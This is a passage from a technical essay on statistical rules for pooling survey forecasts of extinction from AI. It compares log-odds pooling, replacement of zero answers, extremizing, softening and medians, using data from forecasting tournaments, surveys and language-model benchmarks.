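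The members must also agree on the strength of the evidence, and they can fail to do so even when they accept the same likelihoods. Suppose a warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing if AI is going to cause extinction, 40% if humanity will narrowly escape, and 10% if there is no serious danger. Two respondents accept all three figures. One thinks that if extinction doesn't happen, it will be because of a narrow escape, so the sign doubles that person's odds of extinction. The other thinks it will be because there was no serious danger, so the sign multiplies their odds by eight. They disagree about K, so the order of pooling and updating matters again. Mennen's complaint is that log-odds pools change when outcomes are grouped differently. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* traces this to the same cause and does not count it against the rule. An analyst could avoid the problem by asking about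 the separate outcomes, but most surveys ask only about extinction.

### Why a zero has a veto

A single forecast of zero makes the log-odds pool zero, and this veto is hard to remove without changing the pooling rule. The pooled odds are a weighted geometric mean, so any forecaster with a positive weight can make them arbitrarily low by lowering their own odds. If the rule is continuous, the pooled odds must therefore reach zero when that forecaster's odds do.

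Sometimes the veto is right. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start with the same opinions about two tosses of a coin. One learns that the first toss was heads and gives zero to every sequence that starts with tails. The other learns that the second was tails and gives zero to every sequence that ends with heads. Geometric pooling puts 100% on heads followed by tails, the only sequence left. Ordinary averaging puts a third on it and a third on each of two sequences that one of the two people knows to be false. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that other rules, such as one based on the harmonic mean, also get this case right, and that it would be easier for the two people to tell each other what they saw.

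A zero should therefore be able to veto the other forecasts if the forecaster knows that the event won't happen. Russell and colleagues consider treating every probability of one as evidence that can't be false. If that were so, one person's certainties could never contradict another's, and the formula would never have to pool a 0% with a 100%, for which it gives no answer. In a survey of opinions about AI, one person can answer 0% and another 100%, and then at least one of the two answers isn't knowledge.

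Supporters of log-odds pooling can argue that the fault lies in answers of exactly zero or one, and that the analyst should correct those answers and keep the rule. Someone who gives extinction a probability of exactly zero claims to have unlimited evidence against it, and averaging log odds treats the answer that way. Critics reply that a method for combining human opinions must work with the opinions people actually give, and that no single respondent should be able to decide the result. Ord's objection about large stakes is a version of this reply.

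The critics are right that tiny nonzero probabilities can cause the same problem as exact zeros. If the first member of the five-person panel typed a decimal point followed by a hundred zeros and a one, no rule for replacing zeros would apply, and the pooled probability would still be less than one in a billion billion. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that someone who would bet heavily at such odds deserves to be taken seriously. Ord replied that scientists often report a tiny probability calculated from a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Few surveys ask for bets, so an analyst usually can't tell whether a tiny number reflects strong evidence or a model that its user never questioned.

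### Ways to replace a zero

The simplest method is to set a fixed floor and ceiling, such as the 1% and 99% that Bates used. The analyst can replace only exact zeros and ones, or move every answer outside the limits to the nearest limit. Moving every such answer is better because it prevents 99.9% from counting as more certain than 100%, as it did in Bates's data, and stops anyone from avoiding the floor by entering a very small number.

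The response scale can suggest where to put the floor. If a form accepts only whole percentages, a respondent who believes 0.3% has to enter 0% or 1%, so a zero may mean anything below 0.5%. If the form accepts tenths of a percent, that limit falls to 0.05%. A form that accepts any number of decimal places provides no such limit.

A floor can also be set from the other forecasts, as in aggutils, the Forecasting Research Institute's software for pooling forecasts. According to its manual, *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023), the functions for the geometric mean of odds and the geometric mean of probabilities both replace zeros with the 5th percentile of the non-zero forecasts, or with another percentile the user chooses. The manual describes no replacement of ones in either function. A separate function, "preprocess", replaces zeros with a chosen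 percentile and ones with the matching percentile from the top, such as the 5th and the 95th. Its default is the 0th percentile, which is the minimum.

Hickman and Jacobs note that if only zeros are replaced, the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite may not total 100%. In the five-person panel, the software would replace the 0% for extinction with 0.235%, assuming it uses the usual interpolation method in R, the language it is written in. The pooled risk of extinction would then be 1.9%. If the question were about survival, the same respondent would have answered 100%. If the software left that answer alone, the pooled probability of survival would be 100%, which implies a 0% risk of extinction. An analyst can avoid this inconsistency by replacing zeros and ones symmetrically.

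Replacing zeros with the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers also has the odd effect of making people who said 0% less extreme than those who gave the smallest positive numbers. In the panel, the respondent at 0% moves to 0.235%, above the one at 0.1%.

On the other hand, a floor that depends on the other answers moves with them when evidence arrives, unlike a fixed floor. Suppose everyone in the panel learns something that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten, but the respondent at zero stays there. If the analyst replaces that zero with 0.01% both before and after the news, only four of the five odds rise, and the pooled odds grow by a factor of 6.3 instead of ten. The pooled probability rises from 1.0% to 6.1%, whereas updating the first pool directly would give 9.3%. An analyst with a fixed floor can keep the rule externally Bayesian by replacing the zero once, before the first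 pooling, and then updating the replacement like any other answer.

### How much the replacement value matters

Suppose k of n answers are zero, and the analyst replaces each with a small probability ε, whose odds are almost the same as ε. Let G be the log-odds pool of the other n − k answers, expressed as odds. Then

pooled odds ≈ ε^(k/n) × G^((n − k)/n)

The influence of ε depends on the share of zeros, k/n. Making ε ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by 10^(k/n). Dropping the zeros gives G, the same result as replacing each zero with the pool of the nonzero answers.

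In the five-person panel, k/n is one fifth, so each tenfold cut in ε divides the pooled odds by about 1.6.

| Treatment of the 0% answer | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0% |
| Replaced with one in a billion | 0.10% |
| Replaced with one in a million | 0.41% |
| Replaced with 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Replaced with 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Replaced with the 5th percentile of the others (0.235%) | 1.9% |
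| Dropped | 3.2% |

The result varies by a factor of 30 even without the first row, and the four non-zero answers don't help determine which row is right. An analyst who published 0.10% or 3.2% would mostly be reporting a guess about the fifth person.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had a much smaller share of zeros. Of 163 answers to its question about human extinction from AI by 2100, seven were exactly zero. The lowest non-zero answer was about one in 100 billion, and the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers was about one in a million.

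| Treatment of the seven zeros | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|
| Left as they are | 0% |
| Replaced with the lowest non-zero answer | 0.18% |
| Replaced with the 5th percentile of the others | 0.30% |
| Replaced with 0.01% | 0.36% |
| Dropped | 0.43% |

These figures come from pooling yearly risks and converting the result to a risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. Pooling the answers for the whole period directly would raise each non-zero figure by about a twentieth.

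The seven respondents' zeros have a very large effect on the pooled odds if the analyst leaves them in, but only a moderate one if the analyst replaces them with ε. With k/n at 4.3%, each tenfold cut in ε lowers the pooled odds by about 9%, so ε would have to be ten million times smaller to halve them. Choosing a different pooling rule has a larger effect than most of these choices of ε, since the median of the non-zero answers was about 1%.

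An analyst can check whether the choice of ε matters by multiplying the share of zeros by the number of factors of ten over which ε is uncertain. By the formula, if the product is below 0.3, the choice changes the pooled odds by less than a factor of two. An analyst unsure whether ε should be 0.1% or one in a million, for example, is uncertain over three factors of ten. Over that range, the product is 0.13 for the XPT, and the choice hardly matters. For AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which a quarter of respondents answered 0%, it is 0.75, and the pooled odds change by a factor of 5.6. With that many zeros, the analyst should publish results for several values of ε or use another rule.

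Ones have the same effect as zeros in the opposite direction, but when most answers are low they move the pool by many more percentage points. If the panel's fifth answer is 100% instead of 0%, replacing it with 99.99% gives a pool of 29%. Replacing it with a probability one in a million short of certainty gives 51%, and one in a billion short gives 80%. If a panel has equal numbers of zeros and ones and the analyst replaces them with ε and 1 − ε, ε cancels out. Answers of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% pool to 6.1% whatever ε is. That result still assumes that the two extreme respondents were equally close to certain, so its stability doesn't make it more trustworthy.

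### Tests on real forecasts

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions. Log-odds pooling had better Brier scores than the average or median probability, though some more complex methods beat it. An older experiment by David Seaver, with 11 groups of four people and 100 general knowledge questions, found little difference between log-odds pooling and averaging the probabilities. But the individual probabilities in Seaver's experiment lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar results.

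After Sevilla recommended averaging log odds in 2021, a reader tested the advice on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights | Logarithmic score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
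| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

Log-odds pooling beat averaging on every measure. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the pooling rule, and even the weighted average beat the unweighted log-odds pool. Mennen suggested that log odds won only because the forecasters were too cautious, since log-odds pools tend to be more extreme than averages. Sevilla then moved both pools further from 50%, each by the amount that gave it the best score. The Brier scores became equal, but log-odds pooling still did better on the logarithmic score, which is more sensitive to extreme forecasts. Sevilla acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because the adjustments were chosen after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts were also limited to between 1% and 99%, so the test included no zeros and no forecasts as low as many people's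 estimates of extinction risk.

Newer results on language models are less favourable to log odds. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, with the models in each group having answered the same questions, and asked how often a pair of weaker models could match the best model in its group.

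| Share of 1,121 pairs | Linear pool, equal weights | Log-odds pool, equal weights | Linear pool, fitted weights | Log-odds pool, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat the group's best model | 6.2% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 7.5% |
| Came within 5% of its Brier score | 30.8% | 33.5% | 65.1% | 41.7% |
| Did at least as well as both members | 65.7% | 61.5% | 95.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, linear and log-odds pooling perform similarly, and neither is better on all three measures. When the weights are fitted on a random half of each group's questions and tested on the other half, linear pooling is clearly better. In one group of nine models, linear pooling matched or beat the best model with 27 of 28 pairs, while log-odds pooling did so with two.

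The fitted versions don't compare the two rules cleanly, because Peng and colleagues didn't require the weights to total one. In that group, the best linear pair had weights of 0.45 and 0.23, so the pool was about a third lower than a weighted average of the two forecasts. This scaling helps if the models predict "yes" too often. When log odds are pooled, weights that total less than one pull the forecast towards 50% instead. Correcting the models one at a time, with an adjustment that can shift forecasts towards "no", matched the best pair in only two of the 16 groups, so combining models had a separate benefit. The equal-weight columns are still the better guide for an analyst with a survey about extinction, who has no past outcomes from which to fit weights.

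Peng and colleagues' results can't show which rule handles exact zeros better. They state that all their rules return 0% when at least one forecast is 0% and none is 100%, and 50% when there are forecasts of both 0% and 100%. A single zero could therefore bring the linear pool to 0%, just as in log-odds pooling, although linear pooling normally averages a zero with the other forecasts.

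## The case for sharpening the pooled forecast, and for softening it

Linear and log-odds pools both give a probability between the lowest and highest answers. Teams in forecasting tournaments noticed that these pooled probabilities were often too close to 50%, so they moved them towards 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer, a step called extremizing. Its best-known user was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. By 2018 IARPA was using an extremizing rule as a benchmark for other methods.

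### Why pools tend to be too timid

Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two causes for averaged forecasts tending to be too close to 50%. One is random error near the ends of the scale. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 2%, but everyone misjudges the odds by a factor of ten, half of them upwards and half downwards. They answer 17% and 0.2%, which average 8.6%. There is more room for error above 2% than below it, so the mistakes pull the average towards 50%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 2%, because the mistakes cancel. Baron and colleagues say that this cause doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log odds.

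The other cause affects all three rules. Each forecaster stays cautious, knowing that they hold only part of the evidence. If separate evidence moves each of two forecasters from 50% to 80%, all three rules give 80%, although the combined evidence supports 94%.

The size of the correction depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar imagine drawing a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a toss of the drawn coin land heads, and each puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 4/5, which has twice the log odds. An analyst who sees only the two forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

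Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, unless it puts all the weight on one of them. Suppose, for example, that someone repeats the draw from the basket 1,000 times, and the two forecasters always watch different tosses. A forecaster who sees heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed, and one who sees tails gives 0%, since a two-headed coin can't land tails. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

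| What they see | Expected number of draws | Average forecast | Share of draws with the two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and heads | 625 | 67% | 80% |
| Heads and tails | 250 | 33% | 0% |
| Tails and tails | 125 | 0% | 0% |

The average is too close to the middle in the first two rows. Log-odds pooling gets the second row right because the zero there is based on proof. Doubling the pooled log odds would also correct the first row.

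### How far to push

The usual way to extremize is to multiply the pooled log odds by a factor d:

ln(P′/(1 − P′)) = d × ln(P/(1 − P))

where P is the pool and P′ the adjusted forecast. A factor above 1 sharpens the forecast and a factor below 1 softens it. With d = 2, a pool of 20% becomes 5.9%.

An analyst with many resolved questions can look for the factor that would have scored best on them. Sevilla worried that a factor chosen in this way would fit the accidents of one set of questions, and found an alternative in a theorem. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters, n:

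d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

It is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as n grows.

In the theorem, the analyst averages the experts' forecasts and multiplies the average's distance from a known starting point, the prior, by d. However the evidence is distributed among five experts, this rule achieves at least 41% of the reduction in squared error, relative to the prior, that someone with all the evidence could achieve. The guarantee is 34% for the plain average and 20% for copying an expert at random. The factor d is a compromise, since the average needs no sharpening when the experts have identical evidence and, in one of the paper's examples, needs a factor of n when n experts have independent evidence.

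The guarantee assumes that each expert reports the correct expected value given their own evidence and the common prior. It also assumes that evidence has diminishing returns, in a sense Neyman and Roughgarden call "projective substitutes". This means that telling everyone one more expert's evidence must never make it harder for one group of experts to predict another group's opinion. Ord's game with a jack, a queen and a king breaks this condition because one player's card often isn't enough to determine the winner, but two cards are.

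The theorem applies to ordinary averages, so its guarantee doesn't cover Sevilla's use of the factor on log odds. But applying the factor to an ordinary average of probabilities can give an impossible result. The five-person panel's average is 12.2%, and multiplying its distance from a 50% prior by 1.53 moves it to minus 7.8%. Working in log odds keeps the answer between 0% and 100%. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ideally come from data, with the theory only as guidance.

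### Away from what?

If the analyst replaces the panel's zero with 0.01%, the log-odds pool is 1.0%. Multiplying the pool's log odds by 1.53 lowers the forecast to 0.09%, about one eleventh of its original value.

That calculation pushes the pool away from 50%, where the log odds are zero, but 50% is a strange starting point for most events. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. The paper defines extremizing as moving the average further from the forecast everyone would make from the prior information alone. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) similarly moves a weighted average away from the outcome's overall mean.

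Sevilla more hesitantly proposed doing the same for log odds, with a historical base rate as the reference point:

adjusted log odds = b + d × (pooled log odds − b)

where b is the log odds of the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, almost nothing happens to the panel's forecast, because the pool is already there. Other base rates change it a great deal:

| Reference point | Panel's forecast after extremizing |
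|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.01% | 10.6% |
| One in a million | 58% |

Each row uses the same five answers and the same factor. To an analyst who starts at 50%, a pooled forecast of 1.0% means that the respondents have found strong evidence against extinction, and that their combined evidence against it is stronger still. To an analyst who starts at 0.01%, the same forecast means that the respondents' evidence has raised the probability of extinction a hundredfold, and this analyst should conclude that their combined evidence justifies raising it further.

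Past frequencies can settle the choice of reference point for rain or loan defaults, but not for an event without precedent. Humanity has never gone extinct, so its historical base rate is 0%, and putting that into Sevilla's formula gives a forecast of 100%. (The formula multiplies b by 1 − d, which is negative, so a b of minus infinity becomes plus infinity.) An analyst could instead use the extinction rate of other species, or the share of new technologies that caused disasters, but these rates can differ by factors of thousands. The respondents' own starting points can't help much either, because they probably don't share one.

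### How a zero counts twice

A zero that the analyst has replaced lowers the pool, and extremizing away from 50% then multiplies the reduction. With k of n answers replaced by ε, and the others pooling to odds of G, the extremized odds are roughly

ε^(dk/n) × G^(d(n − k)/n)

For the panel, the exponent on ε rises from 0.20 to 0.31, so a tenfold cut in ε now halves the final odds instead of dividing them by about 1.6.

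| Treatment of the 0% answer | Log-odds pool | After extremizing away from 50%, d = 1.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 3.2% | 0.53% |
| Replaced with 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| Replaced with one in a million | 0.41% | 0.02% |
| Replaced with one in a billion | 0.10% | 0.003% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows grows from about 30-fold to about 200-fold. If the analyst leaves the zero in, extremizing has no effect, because d times minus infinity is still minus infinity.

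The amplification is hard to justify by the argument from partial evidence. In that argument, sharpening corrects for caution, on the assumption that people hold back because others may know things they don't. But a respondent who answers 0% has not held back, and sharpening treats the value the analyst chose to replace that 0% as another cautious forecast.

Averaging the probabilities first and then extremizing the average limits the effect of a zero. Extremizing lowers the panel's average from 12.2% to 4.7%. If the analyst drops the zero, the result is 6.8%. This order also fits the argument about random error, which applies to averages of probabilities and arguably not to averages of log odds.

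### When to soften instead

Shared evidence can make the average too extreme even when every expert is calibrated. In an example adapted from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts estimate the chance that a new borrower will default. Both initially consider every default rate equally likely, and each examines two past loans. One finds two defaults and estimates 75%. The other finds one default and one repayment and estimates 50%, so their average is 62.5%.

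If the experts examined four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right forecast is 67%, so the analyst should extremize. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. Then two of just three loans defaulted, and the right forecast is 60%. The average counted the shared default twice, so the analyst should move it back towards 50%, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. They find that the case for sharpening weakens as experts share more of their information. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported the same pattern among superforecasters, whose teams were good at sharing information and gained little from extremizing.

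People who forecast AI risk often read the same reports, so they may be more like the experts with a loan in common. Participants in the XPT also discussed their forecasts in teams. The XPT's log-odds pool for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.36%, with zeros replaced by 0.01%. Multiplying the pooled log odds by 1.73, the factor for 163 forecasters, would reduce that to about 0.006%, or one in 16,000. To defend that number, an analyst would have to believe that the participants still had a great deal of separate evidence after their discussions, and that it pointed away from a starting point of 50%.

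Overconfidence is another reason to soften the pooled forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues assume that experts are calibrated, and would correct the forecasts of any who aren't before pooling. If that isn't possible, the analyst can adjust the pooled forecast instead. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, the group's evidence is worth m separate pieces of average strength, and everyone reports log odds c times as large as they should be. The average log odds should then be multiplied by m/c. This explains why plain log-odds pooling lost nothing in a simulation by Tammet and colleagues. The two forecasters had separate evidence, so m was 2, but they also doubled their log odds, so c was 2 and the right factor was 1.

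If the panel members all relied on the same evidence and doubled their log odds, the right factor would be 0.5, and their pool would rise from 1.0% to 9.2%. Softening depends on the reference point as much as sharpening does. Moving the pool halfway in log odds towards 0.01%, instead of towards 50%, would lower it to 0.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's software includes a simple function for softening an average, "soften_mean". According to Hickman and Jacobs, it removes the lowest answers if the average is below 50% and the highest if it is above, then averages the rest. By default, it removes a tenth of all answers. Hickman and Jacobs acknowledge that this contradicts the usual advice to extremize, but say it does well when some forecasters in a crowd are overconfident. Trimming a fifth of the panel this way removes the zero and raises the average from 12.2% to 15.3%.

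The function corrects overconfidence in only one direction. If the panel's fifth member had said 100% instead of 0%, the average would still have been below 50%. The function would therefore have removed the respondent at 0.1% and kept the one at 100%, raising the average from 32.2% to 40%. When most people give low answers, softening the mean protects the pool from respondents who dismiss the risk, but not from those who are certain of catastrophe.

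### Evidence from tournaments, markets and language models

The early evidence for extremizing came largely from the Good Judgment Project. Satopää and colleagues cite work by Mellers and others that found extremizing can improve group forecasts of international events. In the 2014 comparison of pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions, the best factor for the log-odds pool was between 1.16 and 3.92. That range supports sharpening but gives little guidance on how much to sharpen. Applied to a pooled forecast of 1.0%, the lowest factor gives 0.5% and the highest gives about one in 60 million.

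Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on three machine-learning models' forecasts of defaults on about a million home loans and defects in about 73,000 used cars. The method moved the average forecast further from the base rate in about 80% of cases and back towards it, or past it, in the rest. It improved on the plain average's logarithmic score, from 0.2347 to 0.2327 for the loans and from 0.2966 to 0.2925 for the cars. Most of this gain probably came from giving more weight to the best model, since an average with fitted weights and no sharpening scored 0.2330 for the loans and 0.2932 for the cars.

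Sevilla tested the Neyman–Roughgarden factor on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. The log-odds pool had a logarithmic score of 0.370. Extremizing away from 50% improved it to 0.351. A fixed factor of 1.55, the best Sevilla could find in hindsight, had almost exactly the same score. Extremizing away from 36%, the share of these questions that had resolved "yes", improved the score to 0.340. Sevilla noted that nobody could have known the exact share in advance, though it had been fairly stable over time.

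Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system in which a language model searches the news and forecasts each question ten times. They found that such models forecast too cautiously, answering 60%, say, when the evidence supports 85%, and suspect that training on human feedback is responsible. They scored several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions, using outcomes from July 2024 to June 2025; lower scores are better.

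| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (average of ten forecasts) | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized with d = √3 | 0.1085 |
| Average probability, extremized with d = √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average probability, adjustment fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Average probability, adjustment fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

Extremizing lowered the Brier score by about 5%, and it worked slightly better on the average probability than on the log-odds pool. The best extremizing factor was 2.27 for the system and 1.72, close to √3, for the median forecasts of human superforecasters on the same questions.

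These gains may have little to do with partial evidence. The ten forecasts came from one model with one body of training data, so they shared much of their information, and extremizing at least partly corrected the model's tendency to hedge. A survey respondent who answers 0% has the opposite tendency. Alur and colleagues also point out that the correction helps only if the original forecast is on the right side of 50%.

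### From short-range questions to extinction by 2100

The adjustment fitted to a different benchmark achieved only about half the improvement of the one fitted to the same benchmark, although both benchmarks consist of questions about current events. Extinction by 2100 is much less like either of them, so a fitted adjustment may transfer even less well to it. Neyman suspects that groups whose forecasts lie close together need less sharpening, because agreement suggests shared evidence. By that logic, the widely scattered forecasts about AI would need more. But the scatter may come from incompatible assumptions instead of separate evidence, in which case the argument for sharpening fails.

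The tests also provide little evidence about small probabilities. In the AIA Forecaster data, the largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024, so a benchmark could show a clear benefit from extremizing even if the method worsened forecasts near 0% and 100%.

Under the logarithmic score, lowering the panel's forecast from 1.0% to 0.09% improves the score by 0.009 if extinction doesn't happen and worsens it by 2.4 if it does. The change improves the expected score only if the true probability is below about 0.38%. An analyst would need hundreds of resolved questions with pooled forecasts near 1% to find out whether the true probability is that low for forecasts of this kind.

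## The case for the median, trimming or leaving extreme answers out

Analysts can't test a pooling rule on human extinction, so some prefer a rule that keeps any single answer from moving the result far. The simplest is the median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked. The five-person panel's answers were 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, so the median is 1%. It would still be 1% if the lowest answer were one in a billion instead of zero, or if the highest were 100%. The analyst doesn't have to replace answers of 0% or 100%, or choose between probabilities and log odds, because the answers have the same order on both scales.

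A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of answers at each end and averages the rest. Without the 0% and the 50%, the panel's average is 3.7%, and the log-odds pool of the same three answers is 1.0%. Removing two answers from each end leaves only the median. Winsorizing keeps every answer but moves those beyond a lower or upper limit to that limit. Sevilla suggested setting the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. That would work for the XPT's question about AI extinction, where 4.3% of the answers were zero, so the 5th percentile is above zero. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of the answers were zero, so the 5th percentile is zero and the log-odds pool would still be 0%.

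*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) tests a trimmed mean that can remove more answers from one end than the other. The analyst finds the shortest interval containing a chosen share of the answers and averages the answers inside it. The Forecasting Research Institute's software, aggutils, trims a tenth of the answers by default. Its manual page, *Highest-Density Trimmed Mean*, notes that heavier trimming makes the result behave like the mode, the most common answer.

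For the panel, the shortest interval containing four of the five answers runs from 0% to 10%, with an average of 2.8%. The shortest interval containing three runs from 0% to 1%, with an average of 0.37%. The method keeps the zero and drops the high answers because low probabilities lie close together on the ordinary scale. On the log odds scale, the zero is infinitely far from the other answers. The shortest interval containing three answers then runs from 1% to 50%, and their average is 20.3%, 55 times as high as on the ordinary scale. An analyst who uses this method on small probabilities therefore has to justify the choice of scale.

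The next table shows what happens if the respondent at 0% says 100% instead.

| Rule | With the 0% | With 100% in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.2% | 32.2% |
| Median | 1% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean, one answer removed from each end | 3.7% | 20.3% |
| Highest-density trimmed mean, three answers kept | 0.37% | 3.7% |

The median and trimmed means limit the effect of how extreme an answer is, but which side of the middle it falls on still matters. In a panel this small, one respondent changing sides can multiply the median by ten. In a large survey, the answers near the middle are usually close together, so one person changing sides barely moves the median.

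### How accurate these rules have been

Powell and colleagues compared the rules on forecasts of 462 geopolitical events from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters per event, and on 500 general knowledge statements that about 100 people each judged true or false. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Rule | Geopolitical events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.098 | 0.171 |
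| Trimmed mean, middle fifth kept | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Highest-density trimmed mean | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Extremized linear pool | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| The same, adjusted for skew | 0.046 | 0.098 |

Unlike the tests on Metaculus questions, this test allowed answers of exactly zero and one. For the log-odds pool, Powell and colleagues moved every forecast slightly towards 50%, so that a zero became 0.05%. They know of no principled way to choose how far to move them. Even so, log-odds pooling beat the ordinary trimmed mean on both sets of questions and the highest-density trimmed mean on one. But only about a fifth of the geopolitical events happened, and the plain average was already on the right side of 50% for 91% of the geopolitical questions. Any rule that moves the forecast towards the nearer end of the scale has an advantage on such questions.

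The last row of the table is evidence against trimming. Powell and colleagues used lopsided distributions of forecasts to find questions on which a small group disagreed strongly with the majority. On both sets of questions the small group tended to be well informed, and giving it more weight lowered the Brier score by about a quarter for the geopolitical events. They suspect that a few people had found a decisive fact that others missed. Trimming would often remove those people. They use past outcomes to learn whether to trust minorities, and recommend at least 30 resolved questions with 30 forecasts each. Nobody has such a record for extinction, so an analyst can't tell whether the people at 0% or the people at 90% are the informed minority, if either is.

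Preferring the median to the plain average has better support. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pools the first 30 forecasts on each question in a set of tournaments and finds that the median was generally more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median on the XPT's short-range questions improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants.

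Whether trimming helps also depends on how the pool is miscalibrated. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) explain in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* that a linear pool tends to be underconfident when forecasters disagree widely, and that cutting the outer forecasts corrects this. They recommend cutting the middle forecasts instead when forecasters are overconfident and similar to one another. AI forecasters disagree widely, which favours cutting the outer forecasts, but many of them may also be overconfident.

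### Why AI surveys report medians

An older survey of AI experts shows why the median is practical. Respondents in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081. An analyst can include "never" in a median by ranking it after every year, but has to leave it out of a mean or make up a year for it. A zero causes the same difficulty when the analyst averages log odds.

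AI Impacts publishes means too, but its headline figure for extreme risk is a median, usually 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends that figure partly by showing how little missing answers could change it. About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Suppose the 5% who left were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the second question about extinction. The true medians for the two sets of questions would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. The *FAQ* also accepts that many entries of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean.

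The Forecasting Research Institute likewise reports the XPT's main results as medians, and its data are even more lopsided. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but the standard deviation of their answers was 2.6 percentage points. The mean of a set of probabilities can't be smaller than their variance, so the superforecasters' mean was at least 0.07%, nearly 700 times the median, and almost all of it came from a few high answers.

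The same insensitivity means that the median carries little information about most of the answers. The panel's median is 1% whether the two lowest respondents say 0.3% or zero, and whether the two highest say 2% or 100%. If three of the five say zero, the median is zero, even if the other two are certain of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median was 5% both times.

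Medians also fail to add up to 100%, and they miss by more than log-odds pools do. In Mennen's example of three experts and three exclusive outcomes, the median for each outcome is 25%, for a total of 75%. When opinion splits into two camps, the median depends heavily on how many members of each camp the organizers invited. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the XPT were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. A separate median for each group is more informative than one for everybody.

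### Who answers zero

The XPT's participants gave zeros to several kinds of extinction risk, and most of those zeros came from superforecasters.

| Extinction by 2100 from | Answers | Zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 8 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 159 | 9 | 6 |

The summary below covers the 156 answers on AI that were not zero. The yearly figure is the constant annual risk that would produce a respondent's total risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

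| Summary of the non-zero answers | Yearly risk | Converted to a risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Geometric mean | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

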